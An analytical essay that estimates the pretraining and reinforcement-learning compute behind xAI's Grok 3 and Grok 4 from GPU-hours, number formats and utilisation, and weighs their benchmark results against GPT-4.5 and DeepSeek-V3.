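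If the run used 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch's total would not require unusually high utilization. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's 8-bit peak as 1,979 teraFLOP per second, and the run would need only 32% of that. At the 35% that Patel and Nishball reported for very large models, the same 200 million hours would produce 5.0e26 FLOP, slightly more than Epoch's total.

Epoch's later work on Grok 4 gives a clue to which of these it assumed. It put Grok 4's training at 246 million H100-hours, a figure it reached by scaling up from Grok 3, so Grok 3 must have used fewer. Yet even over all 246 million hours, 4.6e26 FLOP would require 52% of the 16-bit peak, and over fewer hours the percentage rises. Unless Epoch revised its view of Grok 3 between the two publications, it can't have based its Grok 3 estimate on a long 16-bit run at ordinary utilisation. Epoch's estimate of about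 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4 would likewise require 57% of the 16-bit peak over 246 million hours.

Another possible explanation is that Epoch gave weight to Musk's figure of 15. Its total for Grok 3 is 15.3 times its total for Grok 2, almost the same as the ratio of 100,000 chips to Musk's 6,500 effective ones. If Musk was comparing chips and not compute, the larger estimate partly reflects a misunderstanding at the livestream. This is a guess from the arithmetic, and the ratios could easily match by accident.

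The number format matters most because it alone could explain the whole gap. If xAI trained in 8-bit, its chips completed more operations in the same hours, and Grok 3 either processed more tokens or had more active parameters than the lower estimate allows. If xAI trained in 16-bit, Epoch's figure is probably too high by about half. xAI's statements at the launch don't settle which format it used.

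### What "High-precision" means

Epoch's compute estimate for Grok 3 is less reliable than its estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, although it labels both "High-precision". Meta published the numbers that go into the Llama calculation, but xAI did not publish the equivalent numbers for Grok 3.

*Estimation*, a page in Epoch AI's database documentation, explains how Epoch grades its estimates. The best grade, "confident", means a 90% interval of a factor of 3 in either direction, and the next, "likely", means a factor of 10. Epoch's list of large models uses different names, but if "high-precision" corresponds to the best grade, Grok 3's interval would run from about 1.5e26 to 1.4e27 FLOP. The lower estimate of 3e26 is well inside that range, so Epoch's label gives no reason to reject it.

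Grok 3 probably doesn't deserve the best grade under those rules. Epoch still counts an estimate as confident when only utilisation is missing, because plausible values differ so little. It lowers the grade when more is ambiguous, as with MedBERT, a small medical language model whose developers reported one chip running for a week but not the number format, which left the compute uncertain by a factor of 4. Estimates are typically speculative when both the hardware and the training time are guesses. For Grok 3, outsiders know the type of chip and roughly how many xAI had. They have to infer how many were used for the run and for how long, and they don't know the number format, so the estimate seems closer to MedBERT's than to Llama's.

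Epoch is more cautious on its page about Grok 4's training resources, where it warns that xAI's public statements "are often vague" and that its own estimates carry significant uncertainty. The warning concerns Grok 4, and Epoch mentions "known details" of Grok 3's training on the same page. But those details also come from xAI, mostly from the same few people speaking in the same way. A model's chip count is a better starting point than its benchmark scores, so Epoch had good reason to rate this estimate as more reliable than its figures for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The label is best read as that kind of comparison, and it doesn't justify the second digit in 4.6e26.

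Epoch's broader claim is better supported. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) identifies Grok 3 as the first model in the database with an estimate above 1e26 FLOP. Of the scenarios considered so far, only a run confined to a single hall of Colossus would put it below that threshold.

### Three trillion parameters

In November 2025, Musk told investors at Baron Capital's annual conference that xAI's next model, Grok 5, would have 6 trillion parameters. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*, that was double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which puts each at about 3 trillion.

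This is the total, and compute depends on the active parameters, whose share varies between mixture-of-experts models. In the leaked description of GPT-4 it is slightly under a sixth. With the total fixed at 3 trillion, the second compute formula can be turned round to show how many tokens each estimate implies:

tokens = training compute / (6 × active parameters)

If one parameter in eight is active, for example, the model uses 375 billion parameters per token. Training then takes 2.25e12 FLOP per token, so a run of 3e26 FLOP covers about 133 trillion tokens.

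| Active share | Active parameters | Tokens at 3e26 FLOP | Tokens at 4.6e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-eighth | 375 billion | 133 trillion | 204 trillion |
| One-sixth | 500 billion | 100 trillion | 153 trillion |
| One-quarter | 750 billion | 67 trillion | 102 trillion |
| One-half | 1.5 trillion | 33 trillion | 51 trillion |

According to the leak, GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, and the same formula gives about 16 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B. If a quarter of its parameters were active, Grok 3 would have processed about five times as many tokens as GPT-4 on the lower compute estimate and nearly eight times as many on Epoch's. If an eighth were active, the multiples would be about ten and sixteen.

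Token counts this high are possible, because the formula counts a token every time the model processes it and a developer can train on good text several times. Developers can also add synthetic data, meaning text generated by other models, and Buntz reports that xAI did so for Grok 3. But 204 trillion tokens is hard to believe without some sign that xAI had assembled or generated text on that scale. The parameter count is therefore slight evidence against Epoch's estimate, or else suggests that more than an eighth of the model was active.

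The ratio of tokens to active parameters is weak evidence for the same conclusion. At 3e26 FLOP, it is about 360 if an eighth of the parameters are active, 89 if a quarter are and 22 if half are. The ratio of 22 is close to Chinchilla's 20, but Chinchilla used all its parameters for every token, and the best ratio for a mixture of experts may be considerably higher. Many developers also train on more tokens than is compute-optimal, so a ratio of 360 doesn't rule out an active share of one-eighth.

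The 3 trillion figure is approximate, because Musk was giving investors a round number for a model that xAI hadn't finished. If Grok 3 had 2.7 trillion parameters, every token count in the table would rise by about a tenth. The share of parameters that are active matters far more, and without it we can't work out the compute or the amount of training text from the total. The total would also fit a smaller run of 1.5e26 FLOP, with an eighth of the parameters active and 67 trillion training tokens.

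### A range of 2e26 to 5e26

The most defensible estimate of Grok 3's pretraining compute is about 3e26 FLOP, within a range of 2e26 to 5e26. Both ends of the range are based on the reported 200 million GPU-hours, which works out to 2.2e26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation, or 5.0e26 in 8-bit at 35%.

Two calculations that use mostly different facts support the middle of the range. One multiplies Grok 2's compute by Musk's figure of ten, and the other uses the number of chips in Colossus and a run of about three months. Both assume a number format, however, if Grok 2's compute is itself estimated from hardware. If xAI trained both models in 8-bit, both results would be too low. Their agreement is therefore good evidence about the length of the run and the number of chips, but poor evidence about the format.

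The total could be below 2e26 only if xAI left much of the cluster out of the run or used it very inefficiently. Either is possible, since xAI was still installing generators and replacing faulty cables during training. A high estimate of about 7.5e26 assumes 8-bit arithmetic at 35% utilisation for the full 125 days. Every chip would have had to train without interruption from the weekend when Musk declared the cluster online, which contradicts Semafor's sources.

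Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but probably not much. xAI said it trained Grok 3's reasoning version "at an unprecedented scale" but gave no amount, and both that version and a smaller one were still in training at launch. About six weeks passed between the end of pretraining and the launch on 17 February. Running reinforcement learning on 25,000 H100s at 20% utilisation for that whole period would have added 1.8e25 FLOP, or 6% of 3e26. Using a much larger share of the cluster would raise that figure, but the uncertainty about pretraining would still be greater.

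The range from 2e26 to 5e26 is about 10 to 24 times Epoch's estimate of 2.1e25 for GPT-4's training compute. GPT-4 came out 23 months before Grok 3, so the lower estimate for Grok 3 corresponds to growth of about 4.0 times a year and Epoch's estimate to about 5.0. Epoch puts the trend for leading language models since 2020 at roughly 5 times a year, with a 90% interval from 4 to 6. Grok 3 was the largest training run documented at the time, but on either estimate its size was about what the trend predicted.

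The dispute also matters less for returns to scale than the difference between 14 and 22 times GPT-4's compute suggests, because returns are measured per tenfold increase in compute. Grok 3 is 1.15 tenfold increases above GPT-4 if it used 3e26 FLOP, and 1.34 if it used Epoch's estimate of 4.6e26. Using Epoch's estimate instead of the lower one reduces the measured gain per tenfold increase by only about 14%.

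## February to June 2025: What Grok 3's results said about pretraining

xAI published two sets of scores for Grok 3 in February 2025. For one set the model answered directly. For the other it first wrote out a long chain of reasoning, which xAI had trained it to do with reinforcement learning. The direct answers are the better evidence about pretraining, the stage that used somewhere between 10 and 24 times GPT-4's compute. On most tests they put Grok 3 ahead of the rivals xAI chose, but by very uneven margins.

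### Scores with reasoning off

xAI compared Grok 3 and a smaller version, Grok 3 mini, with four models from other companies. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Grok 3 | Grok 3 mini | Gemini 2.0 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 75.4 | 66.2 | 64.7 | 65.0 | 53.6 | 59.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 79.9 | 78.9 | 79.1 | 78.0 | 72.6 | 75.9 |
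| SimpleQA | 43.6 | 21.7 | 44.3 | 28.4 | 38.2 | 24.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 52.2 | 39.7 | – | 16.0 | 9.3 | 39.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.0 | 41.5 | 36.0 | 40.2 | 32.3 | 33.1 |

GPQA consists of multiple-choice science questions that specialists wrote to be hard even for someone with a search engine. xAI used the "Diamond" subset, which has 198 questions with four options each, so guessing would score about 25%. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, with up to ten options per question. SimpleQA tests recall of short facts, such as a name or a date. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, with 30 questions a year across two papers. LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems, and xAI used only those from October 2024 to February 2025, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

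Grok 3 led the next best rival by about 17 points on LiveCodeBench and about 10 on GPQA, which is some 20 of GPQA's 198 questions. Its lead on MMLU-Pro was under one point, and Gemini was slightly ahead on SimpleQA. MMLU-Pro was probably a poor test of scale by then, since six quite different models all scored between 72% and 80%. xAI also reported leads of between half a point and about five points in understanding images, video and long documents.

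The table leaves out Grok 2, the only model for which xAI had stated a compute multiple. A comparison between Grok 2 and Grok 3 would also have held the developer constant.

Grok 3 mini is the closest comparison, since xAI built both models at about the same time. The full model scored twice as high as mini on SimpleQA but only one point higher on MMLU-Pro. xAI recommended mini for technical work that doesn't need much knowledge of the world. So the full model's larger size seems to have helped most with remembering facts, less with science questions, and hardly at all with broad academic exams. But xAI didn't disclose mini's size or training compute, and it may have trained mini on the full model's outputs. If so, the full model's training also contributed to mini's scores.

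### The majority-vote dispute

xAI's headline result for the reasoning version, Grok 3 (Think), was 93.3% on AIME 2025, an exam so recent that its questions could hardly have been in the training data. It also reported 84.6% on GPQA and 79.4% on LiveCodeBench.

xAI got the AIME figure by having the model answer each question 64 times and counting only its most common answer, a method called cons@64. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of its attempts and gives no single wrong answer in more than 10%. With one attempt, it averages 40% on that question, but a vote over 64 attempts almost always gets it right. Voting therefore raises scores without further training, but uses 64 times as much computation per question.

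An OpenAI employee objected that xAI was comparing its voted scores with a rival's single attempts. Data Phoenix, an AI news site, set out the figures for AIME 2025:

| Model | Single attempt | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82 | 90.8 |
| OpenAI o3-mini (high) | 86.6 | – |

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had presented its own results in the same way. Data Phoenix found this not entirely accurate. OpenAI had used the 64-vote scoring for its older model, o1, to show that the new model could beat it even with that advantage, while xAI used it for the model it was promoting.

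The critics were right about AIME 2025, where Grok 3 trailed o3-mini by nine points on equal terms. But according to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini on AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench even without the additional computation.

Grok 3 mini also beat the full-sized Grok 3 on AIME 2025 when each model had a single attempt per problem. The larger model should have won if reasoning scores mainly reflected the size of the pretraining run, so these scores are poor evidence about pretraining. xAI may have got further with the smaller model's reinforcement learning, since both models were still in training and a small model needs less compute to generate practice attempts.

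### Tests by outsiders

Outsiders could do little systematic testing at first, because xAI did not offer API access to Grok 3 until after the launch. The earliest outside evidence came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into chess-style ratings, and an early version of Grok 3 ranked first with 1402.

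Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, a review published the day after the launch, put the lead over the next model at around 20 points. The rating formula converts that into an expected share of votes:

1 / (1 + 10^(−20/400)) = 0.53

Grok 3 would win about 53% of its matchups against the runner-up. Interconnects also noted that Gemini 2.0 Pro had topped every category a few weeks earlier, and that models that rarely refuse requests do better on the site. Musk wanted Grok to be such a model, so some of its lead may reflect style.

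In April, *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported results from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of very difficult mathematics. Grok 3 ranked below o1, o3-mini and Grok 3 mini. OpenAI built o1 and o3-mini to reason at length, and Grok 3 mini has a reasoning mode, so the ranking probably reflects reasoning training more than pretraining.

Nobody seems to have found xAI inflating its GPQA scores. Epoch AI reran the test on the best model from each of eight developers, and its scores did not differ significantly from those the developers had reported. For xAI it tested Grok 4, and its score was within half a point of xAI's. Epoch didn't test Grok 3, but there is no particular reason to distrust its reported 75.4%. Epoch's scores have a standard error of two to three points, which is small compared with a ten-point lead.

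The bigger worry is that xAI may have selected favorable results. Interconnects counted only four language evaluations at the launch, compared with 10 to 20 for similar releases, and said Grok 3 very likely did not win in every category. xAI's written announcement two days later added a few more evaluations.

### On trend, or a small lead for the money?

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, concluded from the launch results that the scaling law was still holding at ten times the compute. He thought rushed work after pretraining might be hiding some of the base model's ability. *Grok 3 Scales Up* also presented the results as a case for massive pretraining.

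Grok 3's results look less impressive given the price. At rental rates, the training run would have cost about $400 million, and the model took first place by a margin that some users would not notice. Interconnects compared Grok 3 to Nvidia's Nemotron 340B, which had overtaken the much smaller Llama 3 70B as the leading model with public weights. Few people adopted Nemotron because the improvement didn't justify the cost of running it.

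These two readings are compatible. Because the scaling law predicts only a modest gain from each tenfold increase in compute, Grok 3 could be on trend and still be too small an improvement to justify the extra compute. Testing whether it was on trend would require comparing its error at predicting text with a forecast from smaller Grok models, but xAI published neither. Mollick was judging from benchmark scores and an Arena ranking, which also depend on everything else that had changed since GPT-4.

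### GPT-4.5

OpenAI ran much the same experiment. It released GPT-4.5 ten days after Grok 3 appeared, and described it as its largest model and a step forward in scaling pretraining. Like Grok 3 with reasoning off, GPT-4.5 answers without a long chain of thought. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) gives scores on several of the same tests:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
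| GPQA | 53.6 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 36.7 | 52.2 |
| SimpleQA | 38.2 | 62.5 | 43.6 |
| MMMU (questions about images) | 69.1 | 74.4 | 73.2 |

GPT-4.5 is a somewhat cleaner test than Grok 3 because it can be compared with a similar model, GPT-4o. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, found that almost all its key characteristics matched GPT-4o's, including its training cutoff date, so it didn't benefit from another year of web text. But OpenAI said it had also improved the architecture and training methods, including new ways of training on data derived from smaller models, so compute wasn't the only change.

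The increase in compute from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o used 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP, and its hardware assumptions for GPT-4.5 imply 1.2e26 to 5.7e26. GPT-4.5 could therefore have used anywhere from 2.4 to 57 times as much compute as GPT-4o. An 18-point gain on GPQA would be excellent for a 2.4-fold increase but modest for a 57-fold one.

Epoch AI's public list gives a benchmark-based figure of 6.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, much lower than Epoch's own view of the model's cost suggests. In September 2025, Epoch wrote that it expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4, which it put at around $500 million. At about $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, 6.4e25 FLOP would cost only about $90 million. At the same rates, $450 million would buy 3.2e26 FLOP, five times the listed figure and about the same as Grok 3.

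Even the September article is inconsistent about GPT-4.5's pretraining compute. Its main text uses a cost of around $200 million, which would buy 1.4e26 FLOP, and the comparison with Grok 4 is in a note to the same sentence. Both figures are well above the listed one. The listed figure would imply that OpenAI matched Grok 3 with a seventh of the compute, but the two runs were more likely of similar size.

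In The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that the company predicts each model's performance from all its earlier models and that GPT-4.5 performed as expected for the next order of magnitude. OpenAI did not publish the prediction, so outsiders cannot check his claim.

The blogger tmychow tried to make such a forecast from public data in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the methods behind them probably changed little. tmychow fitted benchmark performance against pretraining compute for these models, extended the line to ten times GPT-4's compute, and found that GPT-4.5 was on or above it.

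This is the best public attempt at the question, but it doesn't isolate compute either, because GPT-4.5 also had two years of better methods. In an alternative calculation, tmychow started from GPT-4's own scores and assumed that better methods multiply the value of compute by four each year. Over two years, methods would contribute a factor of 16 and the larger run a factor of 10, so on a logarithmic scale, slightly more than half of the predicted improvement would come from methods.

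Many people were nonetheless disappointed. The headline of Kahn (2025), *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, described GPT-4.5's capabilities as already behind competitors'. OpenAI called the model "not a frontier model" in the first version of its safety document but later removed the line, as Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* pointed out. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, for answers that OpenAI's testers preferred to GPT-4o's in 57% to 63% of cases. About six weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from developers.

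tmychow's explanation is that people were comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and the reasoning models, and had forgotten how weak the original GPT-4 was. That accounts for some of the disappointment, but GPT-4.5 also faced a cheaper rival that didn't depend on anyone's memory. The Decoder noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a significantly smaller model, beat it in many areas, and suggested that the cause was progress in synthetic training data since 2023. From Anthropic's comments about cost, Epoch AI puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 1.1e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP. Even the top of that range is probably below what GPT-4.5 used.

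### DeepSeek-V3

The hardest comparison for anyone who credits Grok 3's scores to compute is with DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek disclosed what xAI did not. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion of them active, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The parameter formula gives:

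6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3e24 FLOP

That is about a sixth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, but DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than GPT-4o, a later and better model than GPT-4, on four of the five tests in xAI's table. Better methods and data must explain most of that result, since DeepSeek had less compute than OpenAI. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, counting only the final training run at $2 per GPU-hour.

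Grok 3 used about 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 (the plausible range is 60 to 150 times), or nearly two tenfold increases. It scored 16 points higher on GPQA, 4 on MMLU-Pro, 13 on AIME and 19 on SimpleQA. If the two companies' methods were equally good, each tenfold increase in compute added about 8 points on GPQA.

Three months later, DeepSeek released an update. It apparently kept the same base model and changed only the later training. Microsoft's *DeepSeek V3 0324* gives DeepSeek's before-and-after scores:

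| Test | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 59.1 | 68.4 | 75.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.9 | 81.2 | 79.9 |
| AIME | 39.6 | 59.4 | 52.2 |

The update overtook Grok 3 on two tests and closed more than half the gap on the third. These are DeepSeek's own figures, but Capacity, a trade publication, reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis also ranked the updated model above all proprietary non-reasoning models, including Gemini 2.0 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek made up for most of whatever Grok 3's much larger pretraining run had added to its maths and exam scores, without any new pretraining.

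The substitute was probably reasoning data. According to DeepSeek's report, the original V3 had already been trained on answers written by R1, the company's reasoning model, and had picked up R1's patterns of checking and reconsidering its work. The post-training stage, which included this training, took only 5,000 of V3's 2.8 million GPU-hours, not counting the compute used to build R1. Benchmark tables class a model trained this way as "non-reasoning", although it has learned from a reasoning model's answers.

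Grok 3 may also have benefited from reasoning data. xAI was training its reasoning version at the time and has not said whether any of that data went into the standard model. The standard model's 52.2% on AIME looks suspiciously high next to 36.7% for GPT-4.5, which probably used similar compute, and 16% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reasoning data could explain a good part of Grok 3's lead in mathematics and perhaps some of its lead on GPQA, where many physics and chemistry questions need several steps of calculation.

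SimpleQA is less open to this problem because practice at reasoning does little to supply a fact that the model never learned. Grok 3 also did worst on this test, beating GPT-4o by only five points, while GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 24. Two training runs of probably similar size produced very different amounts of factual knowledge. OpenAI may have used more parameters, or text richer in obscure facts. A reader who saw only one of the two scores would conclude either that pretraining had nearly stopped adding knowledge or that it was still adding a lot, depending on which score it was.

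### How much one step can show

Both runs were also small steps compared with what developers were planning. Grok 3's rivals in February 2025 were newer than GPT-4, and some had probably used more compute than GPT-4 had. If they had used 6e25 to 1e26 FLOP, Grok 3 at 3e26 used only three to five times as much, although people usually describe it as using ten or more times GPT-4's compute. One such step may bring a barely visible improvement while several in a row bring a large one. At Epoch's trend of roughly five times a year, training compute would grow about 600-fold in four years, and a single fivefold step is not enough to judge the value of that growth.

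The argument is sound, but the figure of three to five times depends on a guess about secret training runs. A developer with 32,000 H100s could have reached 1e26 FLOP in three months, but Epoch's range for GPT-4o stops at 5e25, which would mean Grok 3 used at least six times as much compute. DeepSeek-V3 used far less than either. The argument also counts against the optimists, because an increase in compute too small to prove that returns have fallen can't prove that they have held up either.

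Grok 3 may also have got less from its compute than it could have, if xAI made the model smaller than compute-optimal to save on running costs. The size of that loss depends on how far from optimal it was. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted prediction error to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

error = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

If an eighth of Grok 3's parameters were active, it was trained on about 360 tokens per active parameter, compared with the optimal 20 for Chinchilla. It would then be about four times smaller than the optimal model for the same compute, and trained on four times as much text. By this formula, its error above E would be about 10% higher than the optimal model's, equivalent to wasting nearly half the compute. GPT-4, with about 46 tokens per active parameter, would have wasted only about 5%. The increase in effective compute from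 GPT-4 to Grok 3 would therefore be about 8 times instead of 14. The actual waste is probably smaller, since the best ratio for a mixture of experts seems to be higher than 20, and it would be negligible if half of Grok 3's parameters were active.

xAI's inexperience would have had a similar effect. Interconnects judged that all the available evidence put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead of xAI in training efficiently. If xAI needed twice as many operations to reach the same quality, its narrow lead over those companies understates what they could have done with its cluster. The comparison with GPT-4 has the opposite bias, because Grok 3 benefited from two years of published research that OpenAI did not have in 2022. Interconnects thought the simplest explanation was that scale had helped, but allowed that most of Grok 3's performance might come from other techniques.

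A larger increase in training compute would have given clearer evidence, but it was hard to justify in 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs. OpenAI would have had to commit around half of its chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible" when the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments.

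Developers had found that they could improve models more cheaply by scaling reasoning training than by scaling pretraining. In its September article, Epoch estimated that the new reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and keep the same performance. In its example, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training with the new methods matches the performance of spending $200 million and $2 million without them. Epoch warned that the factor was rough and varied by benchmark. OpenAI used this approach for GPT-5, which Epoch believes took less training compute than GPT-4.5. A tenfold saving is a good reason to stop enlarging pretraining runs for a while, even if larger runs were still improving models exactly as much as the scaling law predicted.

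## July 2025: Grok 4's reinforcement learning compute

xAI also shifted its effort from pretraining to reasoning, on a larger scale than any developer had publicly claimed. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, less than five months after Grok 3, and said that it had run the new model's reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". It gave no total in FLOP or GPU-hours. If the phrase refers to chip time, reinforcement learning added between a fifth and a third to the roughly 3e26 FLOP of pretraining. If it refers to arithmetic, the total doubled to about 6e26. The readings differ because chips complete far fewer operations per hour in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

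### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks repeats three stages, which *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls rollout, reward and training. In the rollout stage, the model receives a batch of problems and writes several long answers to each, usually 16 in the systems the paper describes. The answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random. In the reward stage, a program scores the answers, for example by running code against a set of tests. In the training stage, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

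A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares each answer with the others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 answers are correct or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

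A developer therefore needs a large supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time and whose answers a program can reliably check. xAI's launch announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), describes a "massive data collection effort" that expanded the training problems from mostly mathematics and coding to many more domains. A presenter at the launch livestream warned that suitable problems become scarcer as the model improves, according to the transcript in Metacast's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025).

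Steps also get slower as training goes on, because the model's answers get longer. When He and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics, its average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to 10,000 in 320 steps. xAI also trained Grok 4 to use tools such as a code interpreter and a web browser, which added further delay because an answer can't continue until the program or search it depends on has finished.

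### Why generating text wastes chips

In pretraining, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel. During a rollout, the model generates the text itself and must finish each token before starting the next. For each token, the chip reads the weights and stored results from earlier in the answer from its memory, then does a small amount of arithmetic with them.

An H100 can read about 3.35e12 bytes per second from its memory and do about 1e15 operations per second, or about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in two operations per token, which is one operation per byte. A chip generating a single answer would therefore use about a third of 1% of its computing capacity. Generating 300 answers at once would in principle use all of it, but the chip also has to store and read separate intermediate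 results for each answer, which takes memory and time.

Grok 4's size probably made this harder. If it has about 3 trillion parameters, as Musk later said, its weights take up 3,000 gigabytes even at one byte each, while a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. The model would have to be split across at least five servers, which would exchange data over the network for every token. If only one parameter in eight is active, each weight is used for only an eighth of the answers, so the chips must work on about 2,400 answers at once, instead of 300, to be used efficiently.

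Chips also sit idle because answers vary in length. In the standard arrangement, the training stage can't start until the longest answer in the batch is complete. He et al. found that the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout stage. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports that one training run lost half its GPU time to waiting for the slowest worker. Doubling the number of GPUs for rollout made training only 1.2 to 1.3 times faster, so xAI may not have gotten twice as much out of 200,000 chips as it would have from 100,000.

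Developers can recover some of this time by starting the model on new problems while training on earlier answers continues, although the new answers then come from slightly outdated weights. They can also use a method that needs little compute to predict several tokens ahead, and have the model check the predictions in parallel. With this second method and better scheduling, He and colleagues trained up to 2.6 times faster.

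The share of time that goes to rollout gives a way to estimate overall utilisation. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and learning from it takes 6, so updates account for three-quarters of the arithmetic. *EfficientRollout* (2026) notes that the updates also run in parallel far better than the generation does. If they run as efficiently as pretraining, and the model learns from every token it generates, then:

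penalty = 3 / (4 × share of time spent on updates)

The penalty is the factor by which operations per chip-hour fall below the rate in pretraining. The measured time shares give a wide range:

| Source of the time share | Rollout's share of time | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *SortedRL* (2026), answers up to 16,000 tokens | 70% | 2.5 |
| *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* | 70–80% | 2.5–3.8 |
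| He and colleagues, coding, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% | 4.7 |
| He and colleagues, mathematics, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% | 8.3 |
| He and colleagues, 32,000 tokens or longer | over 95% | over 15 |

A penalty of 3 to 5 is a reasonable assumption for Grok 4 and corresponds to rollout taking 75% to 85% of the time. Most published measurements come from much smaller models and clusters than xAI's, so they can't narrow the range much further.

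### What xAI said

In the written announcement, xAI said it had trained Grok 4 using Colossus, "our 200,000 GPU cluster", to run reinforcement learning at pretraining scale. It said new infrastructure and algorithms had "increased the compute efficiency of our training by 6x", and that the run had used "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously".

Each claim is ambiguous. "Pretraining scale" could refer to the number of chips, the chip time or the number of operations. The sixfold gain could mean that each chip completed six times as many operations per hour, or that the model learned as much from a sixth of the operations. In the third claim, it is unclear who had done the previous training.

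The livestream and the press coverage gave two different baselines for the tenfold increase. The Information reported that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields* (Buntz, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba credited the expanded cluster with enabling ten times more reinforcement learning compute than any rival model. The comparison with Grok 3 deserves more weight, because xAI knew how much compute it had used on Grok 3 but could only guess how much OpenAI or Google had used.

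The opening slide of the livestream came closest to quantifying Grok 4's reinforcement learning compute. It showed the same amount of pretraining for Grok 3 and Grok 4, and seemed to show that Grok 4 also had as much reinforcement learning as pretraining. The slide did not specify whether these amounts were operations or chip time.

Other evidence also suggests equal pretraining. xAI charged developers the same for both models, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which suggests that they cost about the same to run. Musk told investors that both "are based on a 3 trillion parameter model", according to a transcript published by The Singju Post. The singular could mean that both models share one base model. But at the launch he said that Grok 4 used "version six of our foundation model", which may mean a new or updated one. Either way, Grok 4's total includes about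 3e26 FLOP of pretraining, because training compute counts everything that went into the final weights. If xAI reused Grok 3's base model, however, it had already done that pretraining for Grok 3.

### Equal hours or equal operations

If xAI meant that reinforcement learning took as much chip time as pretraining, Grok 4's reinforcement learning used about 200 million GPU-hours, the figure that press reports give for Grok 3. If each GPU-hour of reinforcement learning yields a fifth to a third as many FLOP as in pretraining, this adds 6e25 to 1e26 FLOP, for a total of 3.6e26 to 4e26. If xAI instead meant that the two stages used the same number of operations, reinforcement learning added 3e26 FLOP and took far more than 200 million GPU-hours.

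The best published guide to the utilisation rate is Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI study of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. To convert FLOP into cost, they assume that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of peak speed and reinforcement learning 5% to 20%, but their appendix gives 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning. The geometric means of these ranges imply a penalty of 2.3 using the main text's figures and about 7 using the appendix's. A penalty of 3 to 5 lies between the two, but the disagreement within a single study suggests that people outside the companies know very little about this number.

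The next table applies different utilisation rates to 200 million H100-hours and adds 3e26 FLOP of pretraining.

| Utilisation in reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning FLOP | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7e24 | 3.1e26 |
| 5% | 3.6e25 | 3.4e26 |
| 10% | 7.2e25 | 3.7e26 |
| 20% | 1.4e26 | 4.4e26 |
| 40%, the same as pretraining | 2.9e26 | 5.9e26 |

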